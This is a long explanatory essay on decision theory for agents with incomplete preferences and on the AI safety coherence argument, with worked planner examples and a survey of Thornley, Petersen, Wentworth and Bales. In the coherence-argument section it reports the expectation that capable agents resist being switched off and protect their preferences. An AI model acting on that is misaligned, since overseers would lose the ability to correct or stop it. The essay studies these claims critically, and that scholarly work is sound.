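A single utility function is unique up to its zero and unit, but a set of utility functions is less tightly determined by the preferences it represents. Leonetti states that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they expand to the same larger set. The expansion consists of multiplying each function by any positive number, adding any constant, and then including all weighted averages of the results and their limits.

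The designer could therefore add 0.5a + 0.5b to the planner's set without changing any preference, because if u1 and u2 both rank one option above another, so does their average. The same holds for any function between u1 and u2, so only these two extremes determine the planner's preferences. Adding 0.7a + 0.3b would change the preferences. The planner currently accepts losing 2 hectares to gain 3 kilometres, but the new function scores that trade at −0.5, so the planner would no longer accept it.

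The preferences don't assign weights to the functions either, so the planner isn't 50% committed to u1. Counting how many functions in a set favour an option would also be a mistake, because a designer can add redundant functions. Leonetti mentions two more natural interpretations. The functions may be tastes that the agent is unsure it will have in future, or they may belong to different people who share one decision. Wang's ensemble of reward models is a set of the same kind.

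The scales are also arbitrary, which rules out the cautious approach of picking the option whose lowest score is highest. Multiplying u1 by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but can change the options' lowest scores, and therefore which option the planner picks.

### Choosing when the functions disagree

The set describes what the planner prefers, but the planner still has to spend the grant. Add a compromise, C = (4.5, 4.5), and a coin toss between A and B:

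| Option | Score under u1 | Score under u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| B = (0, 10) | 4 | 6 |
| C = (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

An option is *unbeaten* if the planner prefers no other available option to it. If only A, B and C are available, C is unbeaten, because u2 ranks it above A and u1 ranks it above B. An option is *sometimes best* if it has the highest score under at least one admissible function. C is not, because no weighting of u1 and u2 gives it the highest score. If u1 gets weight w and u2 gets the rest, A scores 4 + 2w and B scores 6 − 2w, so at least one of them always scores 5 or more, while C always scores 4.5.

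The admissible functions have to include the averages of u1 and u2, not just u1 and u2 themselves. A compromise scoring (5.5, 5.5) would score below A under u1 and below B under u2, but it would score highest under an equal average, where A and B score 5 each. Adding the averages doesn't change which preferences the set represents, so a rule that counted only the listed functions would again depend on notation. A sensible version of the rule also excludes any option that the planner likes less than another available one, since such an option can still tie for best under one function. When A has 15 hectares, for example, B is still tied for best under u2 even though the planner prefers A.

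The coin toss scores 5 under both functions, so a planner that can choose the toss prefers it to C, and C is no longer unbeaten. More generally, if an agent can choose any lottery over a finite list of options, every unbeaten choice is best under some weighted average. The two rules differ only for an agent that can't randomize, or that doesn't treat randomizing as one more option.

If the utility functions already contain everything that matters, no way of settling the conflict between them would lead to C. Many councils would still choose C, building half a park and half a path, because they consider it fair. They then value fairness in addition to hectares and kilometres, and the functions should include it.

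### Opaque sweetening

The planner preferred the coin toss to C by averaging each function's scores over heads and tails. A puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare casts doubt on this averaging. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone with no preference between A and B who would still have none if either were slightly sweetened. In the planner's case, let A+ be (11, 0) and B+ be (0, 11). There are two opaque boxes. A fair coin decides which box gets A and which gets B, and the right box always gets the extra unit:

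| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A+ | B+ |
| Left box | B | A |

The right box has an expected score of 5.5 under both functions and the left box has 5, so the planner prefers the right box. But it would have no preference if it looked inside, because it would find either A+ and B (if the coin landed heads) or B+ and A (if it landed tails), and it can't rank the options in either pair.

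Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, on which an action is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. This is the sometimes-best rule applied to gambles, and it requires taking the right box. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think this is too strict. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, on which an action is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the alternatives' outcomes. Competitiveness therefore permits taking the left box.

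In Hare's version, the right box contains an extra dollar. His simplest argument for taking that box is that the dollar is a reason to take it, and there is no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues respond with a case where counting reasons this way gives the wrong answer. Your house has burnt down, and a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box, and the charity also adds a suit to each box. You want a suit and casual clothes far more than any other combination, and only the left box can give you both. But counting the contents separately favors the right box, because the boxes have the same chance of containing each voucher and the same chance of containing a suit, and only the right box has a dollar.

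This defeats the argument about reasons but not prospectism, which assigns utilities to whole outcomes and also favors taking the left box here.

They also object that prospectism requires the right box only when the odds are perfectly balanced. If a die put A in the right box on a six and B there otherwise, prospectism would permit either box, although the dollar is still on the right. They are correct about the die, but the odds don't have to be perfectly balanced. The planner prefers the right box whenever the probability that it contains A is between about 0.38 and 0.62. This range depends on how far apart the admissible functions are and on the size of the sweetener.

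In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the right box, as Ralf Bader did in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). They first consider the claim that you may share the attitude of your fully informed self, who has no preference between the boxes. Suppose one gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between these gambles now, even though your informed self certainly will not be. So the claim that you may share your informed self's lack of preference between the boxes needs further argument.

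Their positive argument adds a third box with the left box's prizes swapped, so that it gives A on heads and B on tails. The right box is better than this swapped box however the coin lands, since it gives A+ instead of A on heads and B+ instead of B on tails. If you don't care which side of the coin delivers which prize, the swapped box is exactly as good as the left box. By transitivity, the right box is then better than the left.

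Someone who favours Competitiveness will deny that the left and swapped boxes are equally good. Francis and Gustafsson reply that you surely don't care which side of a coin gives you an apple and which gives you poison, and likewise for an orange and poison. Given transitivity and the principle that you can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, this implies that you shouldn't care which side gives you the apple and which the orange. This is a good argument because it assumes indifference only for coin tosses between outcomes that anyone can rank.

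Bales and colleagues also suggest a stronger principle, on which an agent must choose a competitive action over one that isn't. Francis and Gustafsson show that a closely related principle produces a cycle. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two states, so the principle favours G1. By the same reasoning, it favours G2 over G3 and G3 over G1. Yet all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. The weaker principle, Competitiveness, only permits choices, so it avoids this objection.

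A designer who represents preferences with a set of utility functions is already committed to preferring the right box. In the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, a lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, with no record of which state delivers which prize. The left and swapped boxes are therefore the same lottery, and every function in the set assigns the right box a higher expected utility.

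### When a gamble beats what neither prize beats

The planner prefers the coin toss to C, even though the toss can only yield A or B and the planner prefers neither of them to C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds this pattern objectionable. His example is a consumer who could trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, and who does not prefer making either trade to refusing it, or refusing it to making it. A coin toss between the trades has an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would gladly accept. But Lederman points out that the consumer would receive the result of only one trade, not the lottery itself.

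Lederman therefore proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. With complete preferences this is hardly controversial, since it only forbids preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other's worst. With incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes, Lederman proves that the axiom conflicts with independence, even if the agent does not value apples and oranges linearly. He gives up independence and shows that a reasonably strong theory with Negative Dominance is consistent.

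In the puzzle of the boxes, by contrast, the right box can yield A+, which the planner prefers to A, a possible prize in the left box. Negative Dominance therefore allows a preference for the right box. Lederman's theory is compatible with that preference, but not with the planner's preference for the coin toss over C.

One way to avoid the conflict is to require that if two options are each unranked against C, every option between them is also unranked against C. The coin toss would then be unranked against C. Lederman considers this requirement implausible. An agent that treats parkland and paths symmetrically, and cannot rank a large gain in one against a loss in the other, will have options like A and B on either side of C, with an option better than C between them.

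Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, using a choice between job packages as a counterexample. One package pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both, so you could reasonably prefer the certain package even if you can't rank it against either outcome of the toss. They criticize the axiom for an "overall-ranking fetish" because it depends only on which outcomes the agent prefers overall, not on how much money or vacation they contain.

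Repetition strengthens their case. Suppose a hundred towns each face the planner's choice, and the planner applies u1 and u2 to the combined parkland and paths. If every town tosses a coin, the planner will prefer the combined result to a hundred copies of C as long as between 25 and 75 tosses land heads. The chance of a number outside that range is less than one in a million. Lederman's objection is more persuasive when an agent makes the choice only once, because the results have no chance to average out.

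If the designer rejects independence, acceptable changes no longer form a cone, and the theorem that justified the set of utility functions no longer applies. There may also be no fully satisfactory alternative. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody starts from Hare's boxes and derives a further set of plausible constraints that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy together.

### Preferences in layers

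The machine with an absolute rule against killing has layered preferences that violate continuity, so a set of utility functions can't represent them. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner developed a utility theory for preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. It assigns each option a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares the expected values of the first numbers, moves to the second only if these are exactly equal, and continues down the list in the same way, much as a dictionary orders words.

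Even without lotteries, a single real number cannot always replace the list. Suppose a function u represented the agent's ranking of all pairs (x, y), where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and the agent compares x first, using y only to break ties.

1. For each x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
2. A larger x beats a smaller one whatever the second entries are, so the gaps for different values of x do not overlap.
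3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each x has a fraction of its own.
4. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such u exists.

A set of several functions can't represent these preferences either. Any gamble with some chance of (1, 0), and (0, 0) otherwise, beats (0, 1), however small the chance. Every function in the set would therefore have to score each such gamble at least as high as (0, 1). As the chance shrinks to zero, every function would have to score (0, 0) at least as high as (0, 1), but the preferences rank (0, 1) above (0, 0). McCarthy and colleagues prove that, in general, preferences must satisfy a continuity axiom for any set of functions to represent them.

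Ranked lists of goals are easy to program, but they behave badly under uncertainty. Suppose a machine's top layer is the expected number of deaths and the layer below is money. One plan has a one in a million risk of a death, and another has a risk of 1.0001 in a million but saves $5 million. The machine chooses the first plan and gives up the $5 million, because money counts only when the two risks are exactly equal. Two separately estimated risks are almost never equal, so small errors in the estimates will determine what the machine does. The same problem arises if the top layer includes obedience to shutdown instructions.

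One repair is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can make the machine's preferences cyclic. Suppose the machine treats two risks as tied if they differ by less than one in a million, and then prefers the plan that saves more money. If three plans have risks of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 in a million and save $0, $1 million and $2 million respectively, it prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each pair is tied on risk. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by more than one in a million.

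Sorting risks into fixed bands avoids the cycle but violates independence. If the bands are one in a million wide, risks of 0.9 and 1.1 in a million fall into different bands, so the agent prefers the safer plan. Mixing each plan equally with a riskless one reduces the risks to 0.45 and 0.55 in a million. These fall into the same band, so the agent now prefers the cheaper plan.

### Sets of probabilities

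An agent may also fail to rank options because its beliefs are imprecise. Suppose it values money linearly and believes only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains then has an expected value between $3 and $6. If the agent prefers one option to another only when it has the higher expected value at every probability in that range, it will have no preference between the ticket and $4, or between the ticket and $4.10. Incommensurable values can produce the same pattern, but here a better forecast could give the agent a preference.

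Nau distinguishes models in which only the probabilities vary, only the utilities vary, both vary separately, or each probability distribution is paired with its own utility function. Pairing them causes a technical problem, because averaging the products of probability and utility from two pairs may give values that no single pair could produce. Suppose one adviser gives rain a probability of 0.2 and a picnic a utility of 0.2, and another gives both 0.8, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. For a picnic in the rain, the products are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. For a dry picnic, both are 0.16. The averaged probabilities of rain and dry weather are both 0.5, and dividing by them seems to give a picnic a utility of 0.68 in the rain and 0.32 in dry weather, although neither adviser thought the weather affected its value. Nau shows that ruling out such averages takes a stronger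 axiom than the usual one that tastes do not depend on the state of the world.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes an alternative to requiring agreement among all the probabilities. Under this standard, an agent prefers one act to another exactly when both an optimistic and a pessimistic evaluation favour it.

### Choices that follow no ranking

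Everything so far has assumed transitivity, at least for the agent's considered preferences. Leonetti shows that a family of sets of utility functions can represent an agent that satisfies independence and ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, even if it violates completeness, transitivity or continuity. The agent ranks x at least as high as y when every set contains at least one function that gives x at least as high an expected utility as y. A majority vote among three criteria has this form, with the three possible pairs of criteria as the sets. Such votes can produce cycles, as ELECTRE's did without its rule about trailing, so in some menus every option loses to another.

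Under the sometimes-best rule, whether the planner may choose an option can also depend on which other options are available, even though the planner's preferences are transitive. The planner may choose C over A, because C is better under u2, and C over B, because C is better under u1. When all three are available, the rule excludes C because it is best under neither function. No table of pairwise comparisons can reproduce this exclusion, since C is a permitted choice against A alone and against B alone.

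People's choices can also depend on the menu for social reasons. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the medium slice when a large one is available and the small slice when it isn't. Treating the same slice on different menus as different outcomes would restore a ranking, but the designer would have to list every outcome once for every menu in which it might appear. It is simpler to program the guest's rule directly, as a function that takes a menu and returns the acceptable choices.

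## Whether an advanced agent must have a utility function

A designer who gives a planner two utility functions may be wasting the effort if every capable machine ends up with one. Some AI safety researchers expect exactly that. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in papers from 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the case in essays from 2015 and 2019. It is known as the coherence argument and has two premises:

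1. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid dominated strategies, which leave it worse off, by its own preferences, than another course it could have followed.
2. An agent that no utility function represents is liable to follow dominated strategies.

If both are true, every sufficiently capable agent has a utility function that represents its behaviour, though the function need not appear anywhere in its code. Supporters often add that such agents will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

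If the argument is sound, any machine built to leave two careers unranked because its user does will either waste its user's money or start ranking them as it becomes more capable.

### What the theorems assume

Supporters usually cite "coherence theorems" to defend the second premise. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems and concluded that none of them establishes the premise.

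| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | Some utility function represents the preferences |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar axioms, including completeness, but no given probabilities | Some probabilities and utilities together represent the preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Unless those beliefs obey the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees it a loss |
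| Cox | Degrees of belief meet certain consistency conditions | The beliefs behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | Preferences are already complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that exclude no possibility |

The theorems in the first two rows aren't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems involve a guaranteed loss, but they restrict only beliefs, so an agent could have flawless probabilities for rain and still be unable to rank a park against a cycle path. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, but it assumes completeness.

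Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claims to derive a utility function from only the absence of weaknesses that others could exploit. In his view, Omohundro shows at most that preferences must not run in a circle, then assumes that preferences without circles rank every pair of options. The planner with two utility functions is a counterexample to that assumption, since its preferences contain no circles but leave many pairs unranked.

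Critics reply that Thornley defines a coherence theorem too narrowly, since every theorem has assumptions and a short summary in English can't list them all. One critic offered a small theorem to show that coherence theorems exist. Imagine an agent that can name, for any two states of the world, the sum it would pay to move from one to the other (a negative sum means somebody would have to pay the agent). Suppose no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to go from Z back to X, so its preferences can't run in a circle.

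Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The proof also assumes completeness from the start, because it gives the agent a price for every move. The critics are right that much of this dispute is about words, but completeness is the assumption in question here, so a summary that omits it misrepresents what anyone has proved.

Some critics also defend completeness itself. One view is that gaps in a ranking make no sense in principle, and that a person who seems unmoved by a small improvement is nearly indifferent and hasn't noticed the difference. This repeats the explanation from ignorance, which has trouble with improvements that the chooser clearly notices. A better defence is that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, somebody could build an equally capable and often simpler one with complete preferences. That may well be true, but it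 only shows what designers could build, and a designer who wants the gaps has no reason to build the alternative.

### A money pump against gaps

Since no theorem proves completeness without further assumptions, defenders of completeness need a separate argument. Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*.

Suppose the planner from the last section, whose two utility functions weight parkland and paths 60:40 and 40:60, has a contract for A, 10 hectares of parkland. A developer offers to swap A for B, 10 kilometres of cycle path. The planner can't rank the two, so it may accept. The developer then offers A−, a park of 9 hectares, in exchange for B. A− scores 5.4 and 3.6 while B scores 4 and 6, so the planner can't rank these either, and it may accept again and end up with 9 hectares when it could have kept 10.

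The developer can repeat this only a limited number of times. The park can shrink from 10 hectares to 7 in one-hectare steps, but the planner will refuse to swap the paths for 6 hectares, because 6 hectares score only 3.6 and 2.4. Cyclic preferences set no such limit, so an agent that has them will give something up each time it goes around the cycle.

The agent with circular preferences wants every trade it makes, so its preferences lead it to the loss. The planner's preferences allow the loss but don't require it, because the planner could turn down either offer without acting against any preference. If it tossed a coin for each offer, it would lose a hectare only a quarter of the time.

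Gustafsson thinks that merely permitting the loss is bad enough. He holds that rationality requires complete preferences, and that a rational agent's preferences should not allow a sure loss the agent can foresee. The planner could foresee this one because it knew about both offers in advance. Gustafsson assumes that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on what it can still get. A is no longer available when the second offer arrives, and a planner that had never owned A would be free to pick either B or A−, so this planner must be too. The assumption is appealing because it also explains why people should ignore money they have already spent and can't recover.

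Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If this pump fails to establish completeness, those arguments don't apply to an agent like the planner. An agent whose strict preferences form a simple cycle can still be exploited, but transitivity requires more than the absence of such cycles.

### Remembering what you turned down

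Thornley avoids this problem with a rule that an agent never settles for anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The planner turned down A when it accepted B. A− is worse than A, so the planner refuses the second swap and keeps the paths, which it does not rank below the park it started with.

If an agent has transitive preferences and foresight, the rule only settles choices that its preferences leave open and never forces it to act against them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule excludes Y, which is a problem only if the agent prefers Y to Z. But in that case Z is also worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent with foresight would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options. An agent with circular preferences, as Gustafsson notes, can stick to a safe plan only by refusing, at some point,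 a trade that it strictly prefers.

An agent can also end up worse off by being too careful. Suppose the developer will swap A for B and then B for A+, a park of 11 hectares. A planner that trades only when it prefers the new option will stay with A and miss the extra hectare. Thornley therefore also applies the rule to future trades. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, discards any that lead to a worse outcome than another available sequence, and picks freely among the rest.

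Sami Petersen worked out a formal version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable from its current position and was not previously worse than another such plan. Petersen proves that such an agent will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. His proof doesn't require full transitivity, only that no chain of "at least as good" rankings containing a strict preference leads from an option back to itself.

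Petersen's proofs cover several ways of planning. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, the guarantee holds as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. That condition fails if, for example, somebody predicts the agent's later choices and acts on the prediction. For an agent that reasons backwards from its last decision, the guarantee holds even then.

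The drawback is that the agent's choices then depend on its past. When two planners with the same preferences choose between B and A−, one can take A− under the rule, but the other can't because it used to own A. An observer who sees only the current options can't predict what either will do. A machine that follows the rule also needs a reliable record of its earlier options, and if someone wipes the record, the developer can start again.

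Gustafsson's assumption rules out this dependence on the past, so his pump works only if a capable agent would respect that assumption, and there is little reason to think it would. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice because honouring them usually means doing something you would rather not do. The planner, though, uses its memory only when its preferences don't settle the choice, and in this case doing so saves a hectare. Even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, anyone predicting how machines will behave needs a reason to think they would discard a record that is easy to keep and protects them from loss.

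### Does memory fill the gaps?

The rule may also gradually erase the preferential gaps it is meant to protect. After trading A for B, the agent will always refuse to trade B for A−, just as if it preferred B. If each decision adds a constraint like this, an agent that has made enough decisions might behave as though it could rank every option.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its possible choices, because the agent chooses a whole plan at the outset and its later choices only carry out that plan. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay.

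Choices that the agent never imagined are harder. Petersen shows that if such surprises bring no new outcomes within reach, the agent's choices stay as free as before. If they do bring new outcomes, some gaps can close, but he shows that the number is limited. If the options fall into groups such that the agent can rank two options exactly when they share a group, it can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are groups. The result doesn't cover chance events or the planner, whose options can't be grouped this way. A grant that provides both 10 hectares and 10 kilometres is better than either A or B, so it would have to share a group with each of them, but A and B can't share a group because the planner can't rank them.

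The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected, in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that this rule defines the problem away. As he understands it, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the gaps in its preferences close immediately. Nobody knew beforehand which plan the agent would pick, but that is little reassurance to someone who cares about what it does next.

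Wentworth is right about behaviour within a single plan, but across separate choices the agent can act in ways that a utility maximizer with fixed preferences over these outcomes would not. Thornley gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+, a slightly better version of B. If it preferred either A or B, it would have refused one of the first two trades, and if it were indifferent, it would have taken B+. The planner could behave this way without breaking Thornley's rule, since 11 kilometres of path score 4.4 and 6.6 while the park scores 6 and 4. An observer who infers a preference from each choice will therefore sometimes predict the next one wrongly.

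### Committees and contracts

Wentworth had earlier held the opposite view. In a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*, he argued that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit even though no utility function represents the market as a whole. He concluded that any such system resembles a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. A set of utility functions that must all agree has this form, with one member for each function.

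Wentworth later changed his mind after an argument from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, and set out the new view with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Two friends, John and David, share a pizza and accept a swap only if both like the new topping better. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
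| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading their mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would do better with a contract under which each gives up some vetoes.

In an invented example, the friends start with mushroom and are offered anchovy on 30 evenings, and they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni on 60 evenings. Without a contract, they refuse every offer and eat 30 mushroom pizzas and 60 anchovy pizzas. Under the contract, John accepts anchovy every time, and David accepts pepperoni on half of his 60 evenings, chosen at random. They still eat about 60 anchovy pizzas, but 30 pepperoni pizzas replace the 30 mushroom ones. John's total rises from 120 to 150 and David's from 210 to 240.

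Wentworth and Lorell argue that a bargain of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, which is the pattern the small improvement test detects. If they are right, an agent with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, and only utility maximizers have no further bargain to make. They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. For example, John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and, most oddly, they plan far ahead when they sign the contract but never when they trade.

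Thornley's reply focuses on this last problem. The friends lose out because they veto any swap that looks bad at the time. If they know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, they can accept the anchovy and then swap it, without a contract or new preferences. If they don't know pepperoni is coming, they miss it, but they won't notice a loss and so have no reason to change. So the contract helps only when a farsighted designer is building a shortsighted agent.

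Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead and still not know which offers it will get. This is normal outside simple examples, but the planner can handle it. Suppose it has the 10-hectare park, and swapping it for the paths would give it some chance of later trading them for an 11-hectare park. If that chance is 50%, accepting the paths has expected scores of 5.3 and 5.2, against the park's 6 and 4. Only the second function favours the paths, so the planner has no preference and may do either. If the chance is above about 77%, both functions favour the paths, and the planner accepts.

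Another critic objected that a planner who keeps the park at 50% still does badly because, whatever happens, swapping leads to something either better than the park or unranked against it. This objection assumes that an agent should prefer any option that meets this condition. Francis and Gustafsson used three gambles to show that this principle can make preferences cyclic, and Thornley rejects it for the same reason. An agent that followed it to avoid exploitation would open itself to the oldest money pump, which exploits cyclic preferences.

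Thornley's reply doesn't rule out a farsighted designer. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or neural network training could play this role by adjusting an agent's preferences until it stops missing bargains. This is the most plausible way for gaps in the preferences to disappear. But training that penalizes missed bargains should also reward looking ahead, and an agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract. Whether a real training process would remove the gaps or teach the agent to look ahead is an empirical question.

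Thornley also concedes that a capable agent may not resist a change that fills its preference gaps, even if nothing pushes it to make that change itself. Agents often have a reason to protect their preferences, because an agent that came to want something else would make choices it now considers bad. This reason doesn't clearly apply to gaps. If an agent that can't rank A and B comes to prefer A, it will choose A, and it has no objection to that now.

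### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The dispute so far has been about whether gaps lead to losses, but the philosopher Adam Bales examines the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He rejects both of its core premises, that a money pump exists for each of the four axioms and that advanced AI won't be exploitable. He also rejects the claim that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility would help us predict what it does. The argument doesn't need that claim, but its conclusion would be of little use without it.

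His objection to the claim about money pumps concerns continuity. An agent that violates this axiom, as the machine with an absolute rule against killing does, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the outcome it refuses to risk, the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance, and so on for ever smaller chances. The penny does buy a reduction in risk, so the agent is not guaranteed a loss, though its behaviour looks foolish. The agent would not be easy to swindle either. If someone promised to prevent an infinitely bad outcome for £100, it would ask whether they were lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

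Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump against gaps succeeds when the aim is to predict how an AI will behave. He doesn't argue the point, but he doesn't need to, since the failure of the argument for continuity is enough for his case.

To cast doubt on the claim that advanced AI won't be exploitable, Bales first considers organizations under strong pressure to perform. Company boards decide by majority vote, even though majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If these cycles harmed companies in practice, we might expect competition to have eliminated majority voting. Bales calls this argument handwavey, and he is right, because few boards face a trader who offers them X, Y and Z in rotation.

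His comparison of costs and benefits is stronger. Immunity to money pumps is useful only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Most exploitation works in other ways, such as fraud or an employer's use of bargaining power, and a perfect utility function protects against neither. Immunity also takes effort that developers could put into, say, teaching the machine to understand the stock market. With a detailed enough model of the world, exact maximization is computationally intractable, so a real machine could only approximate it.

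An AI that can be exploited because its preferences are circular might also have reason not to build a successor without that flaw. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the circle has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If it ends up preferring A to C, it will spend resources to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as a change for the worse.

The claim about prediction fails for a different reason. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if we can define the outcomes however we like, so saying that an AI maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. To predict what the AI will do, we have to know something about what its utility function contains. Bales points out that we may then learn more from the AI's goals than from the mathematics.

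### What is left of the argument

One of the two premises, that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, holds in a weaker form. Developers will try to remove serious mistakes, so a more capable agent will probably make fewer of them, at least in situations it often encounters or where others are trying to exploit it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that advanced AI won't necessarily be coherent. Neither source estimates how strong the pressure is, and it could be weak.

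It is not true in general that an agent without a utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies. The claim holds for an agent with cyclic strict preferences if it considers each trade on its own. It fails for layered preferences, which violate continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against such violations. For incomplete preferences, it holds only if the agent ignores the options it has turned down or fails to look ahead, and a capable agent has no obvious reason to do either. The strongest remaining argument for completeness is that training could fill the gaps in the preferences of an agent too shortsighted to work around them.

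Capable agents don't have to be utility maximizers, though many may turn out to be. Even a machine that passes every test of coherence could have the wrong goals. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes this point about language models, citing work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Finding out whether a particular machine has a utility function, and what that function rewards, requires examining the machine.

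## Inferring a utility function from an agent's choices

If capable machines need not be utility maximizers, we can try to find out whether a particular machine is one by watching what it chooses. Researchers now do this with language models by asking them thousands of times which of two outcomes they would prefer. But any behaviour fits some utility function, and agents with opposite goals can behave identically. Researchers therefore need assumptions from outside the choice data to conclude anything from it.

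### A function that fits anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the first of these points against the coherence argument. Call an agent's complete rule for acting its policy, and call everything it observes and does from start to finish a history. Now define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one the policy would take, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Any agent maximizes expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history its policy can produce and never assigns more than 1. Grace (2021) applies this to a creature that only twitches on the ground. The same construction works for an agent that pays a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A, because its utility function can assign 1 to histories that contain those swaps.

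We can't use a function like this to predict what an agent will do, because we have to know the agent's policy before we can write the function down. The function doesn't summarize the policy either. An ordinary utility function over five outcomes is just five numbers, and from them we can work out the agent's choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries. But a machine that takes one of two actions at each of 20 steps has more than a million sequences of actions, and the function over histories has to assign 0 or 1 to each.

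The claim that an agent has a utility function can therefore be false only if we restrict what counts as an outcome. Suppose an outcome consists of the good the agent holds at the end and the money it has left. The agent that made three swaps ends up with A, as it began, but three pence poorer. No utility function that increases with money can explain those choices. But a restriction can also exclude something the agent cares about. For example, someone who wants to win an election honestly cares how the result came about, not just what it was.

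Defenders of the coherence argument reply that training supplies the restriction. Developers usually grade machines on results, so training should eliminate a preference for going round in circles. This is plausible, but it depends on how people train machines and doesn't follow from consistency alone. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) likewise concludes that Shah is broadly correct, but that the issue is more complex than he suggests.

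### Three agents with the same behaviour

Even with a fixed list of outcomes, an agent's choices depend on how well it pursues its goals as well as on what they are. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Consider again the machine that dispatches parcels, and suppose it always sends them as early as it can. Let R be a reward that is higher the sooner a parcel arrives. At least three accounts fit the machine's behaviour:

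- It wants R, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- It wants the opposite, −R, but errs every time and takes the action with the lowest reward.
- It wants nothing, and follows a built-in rule to send parcels early.

More observations won't help, because the three accounts agree about every situation, including those nobody has tested yet.

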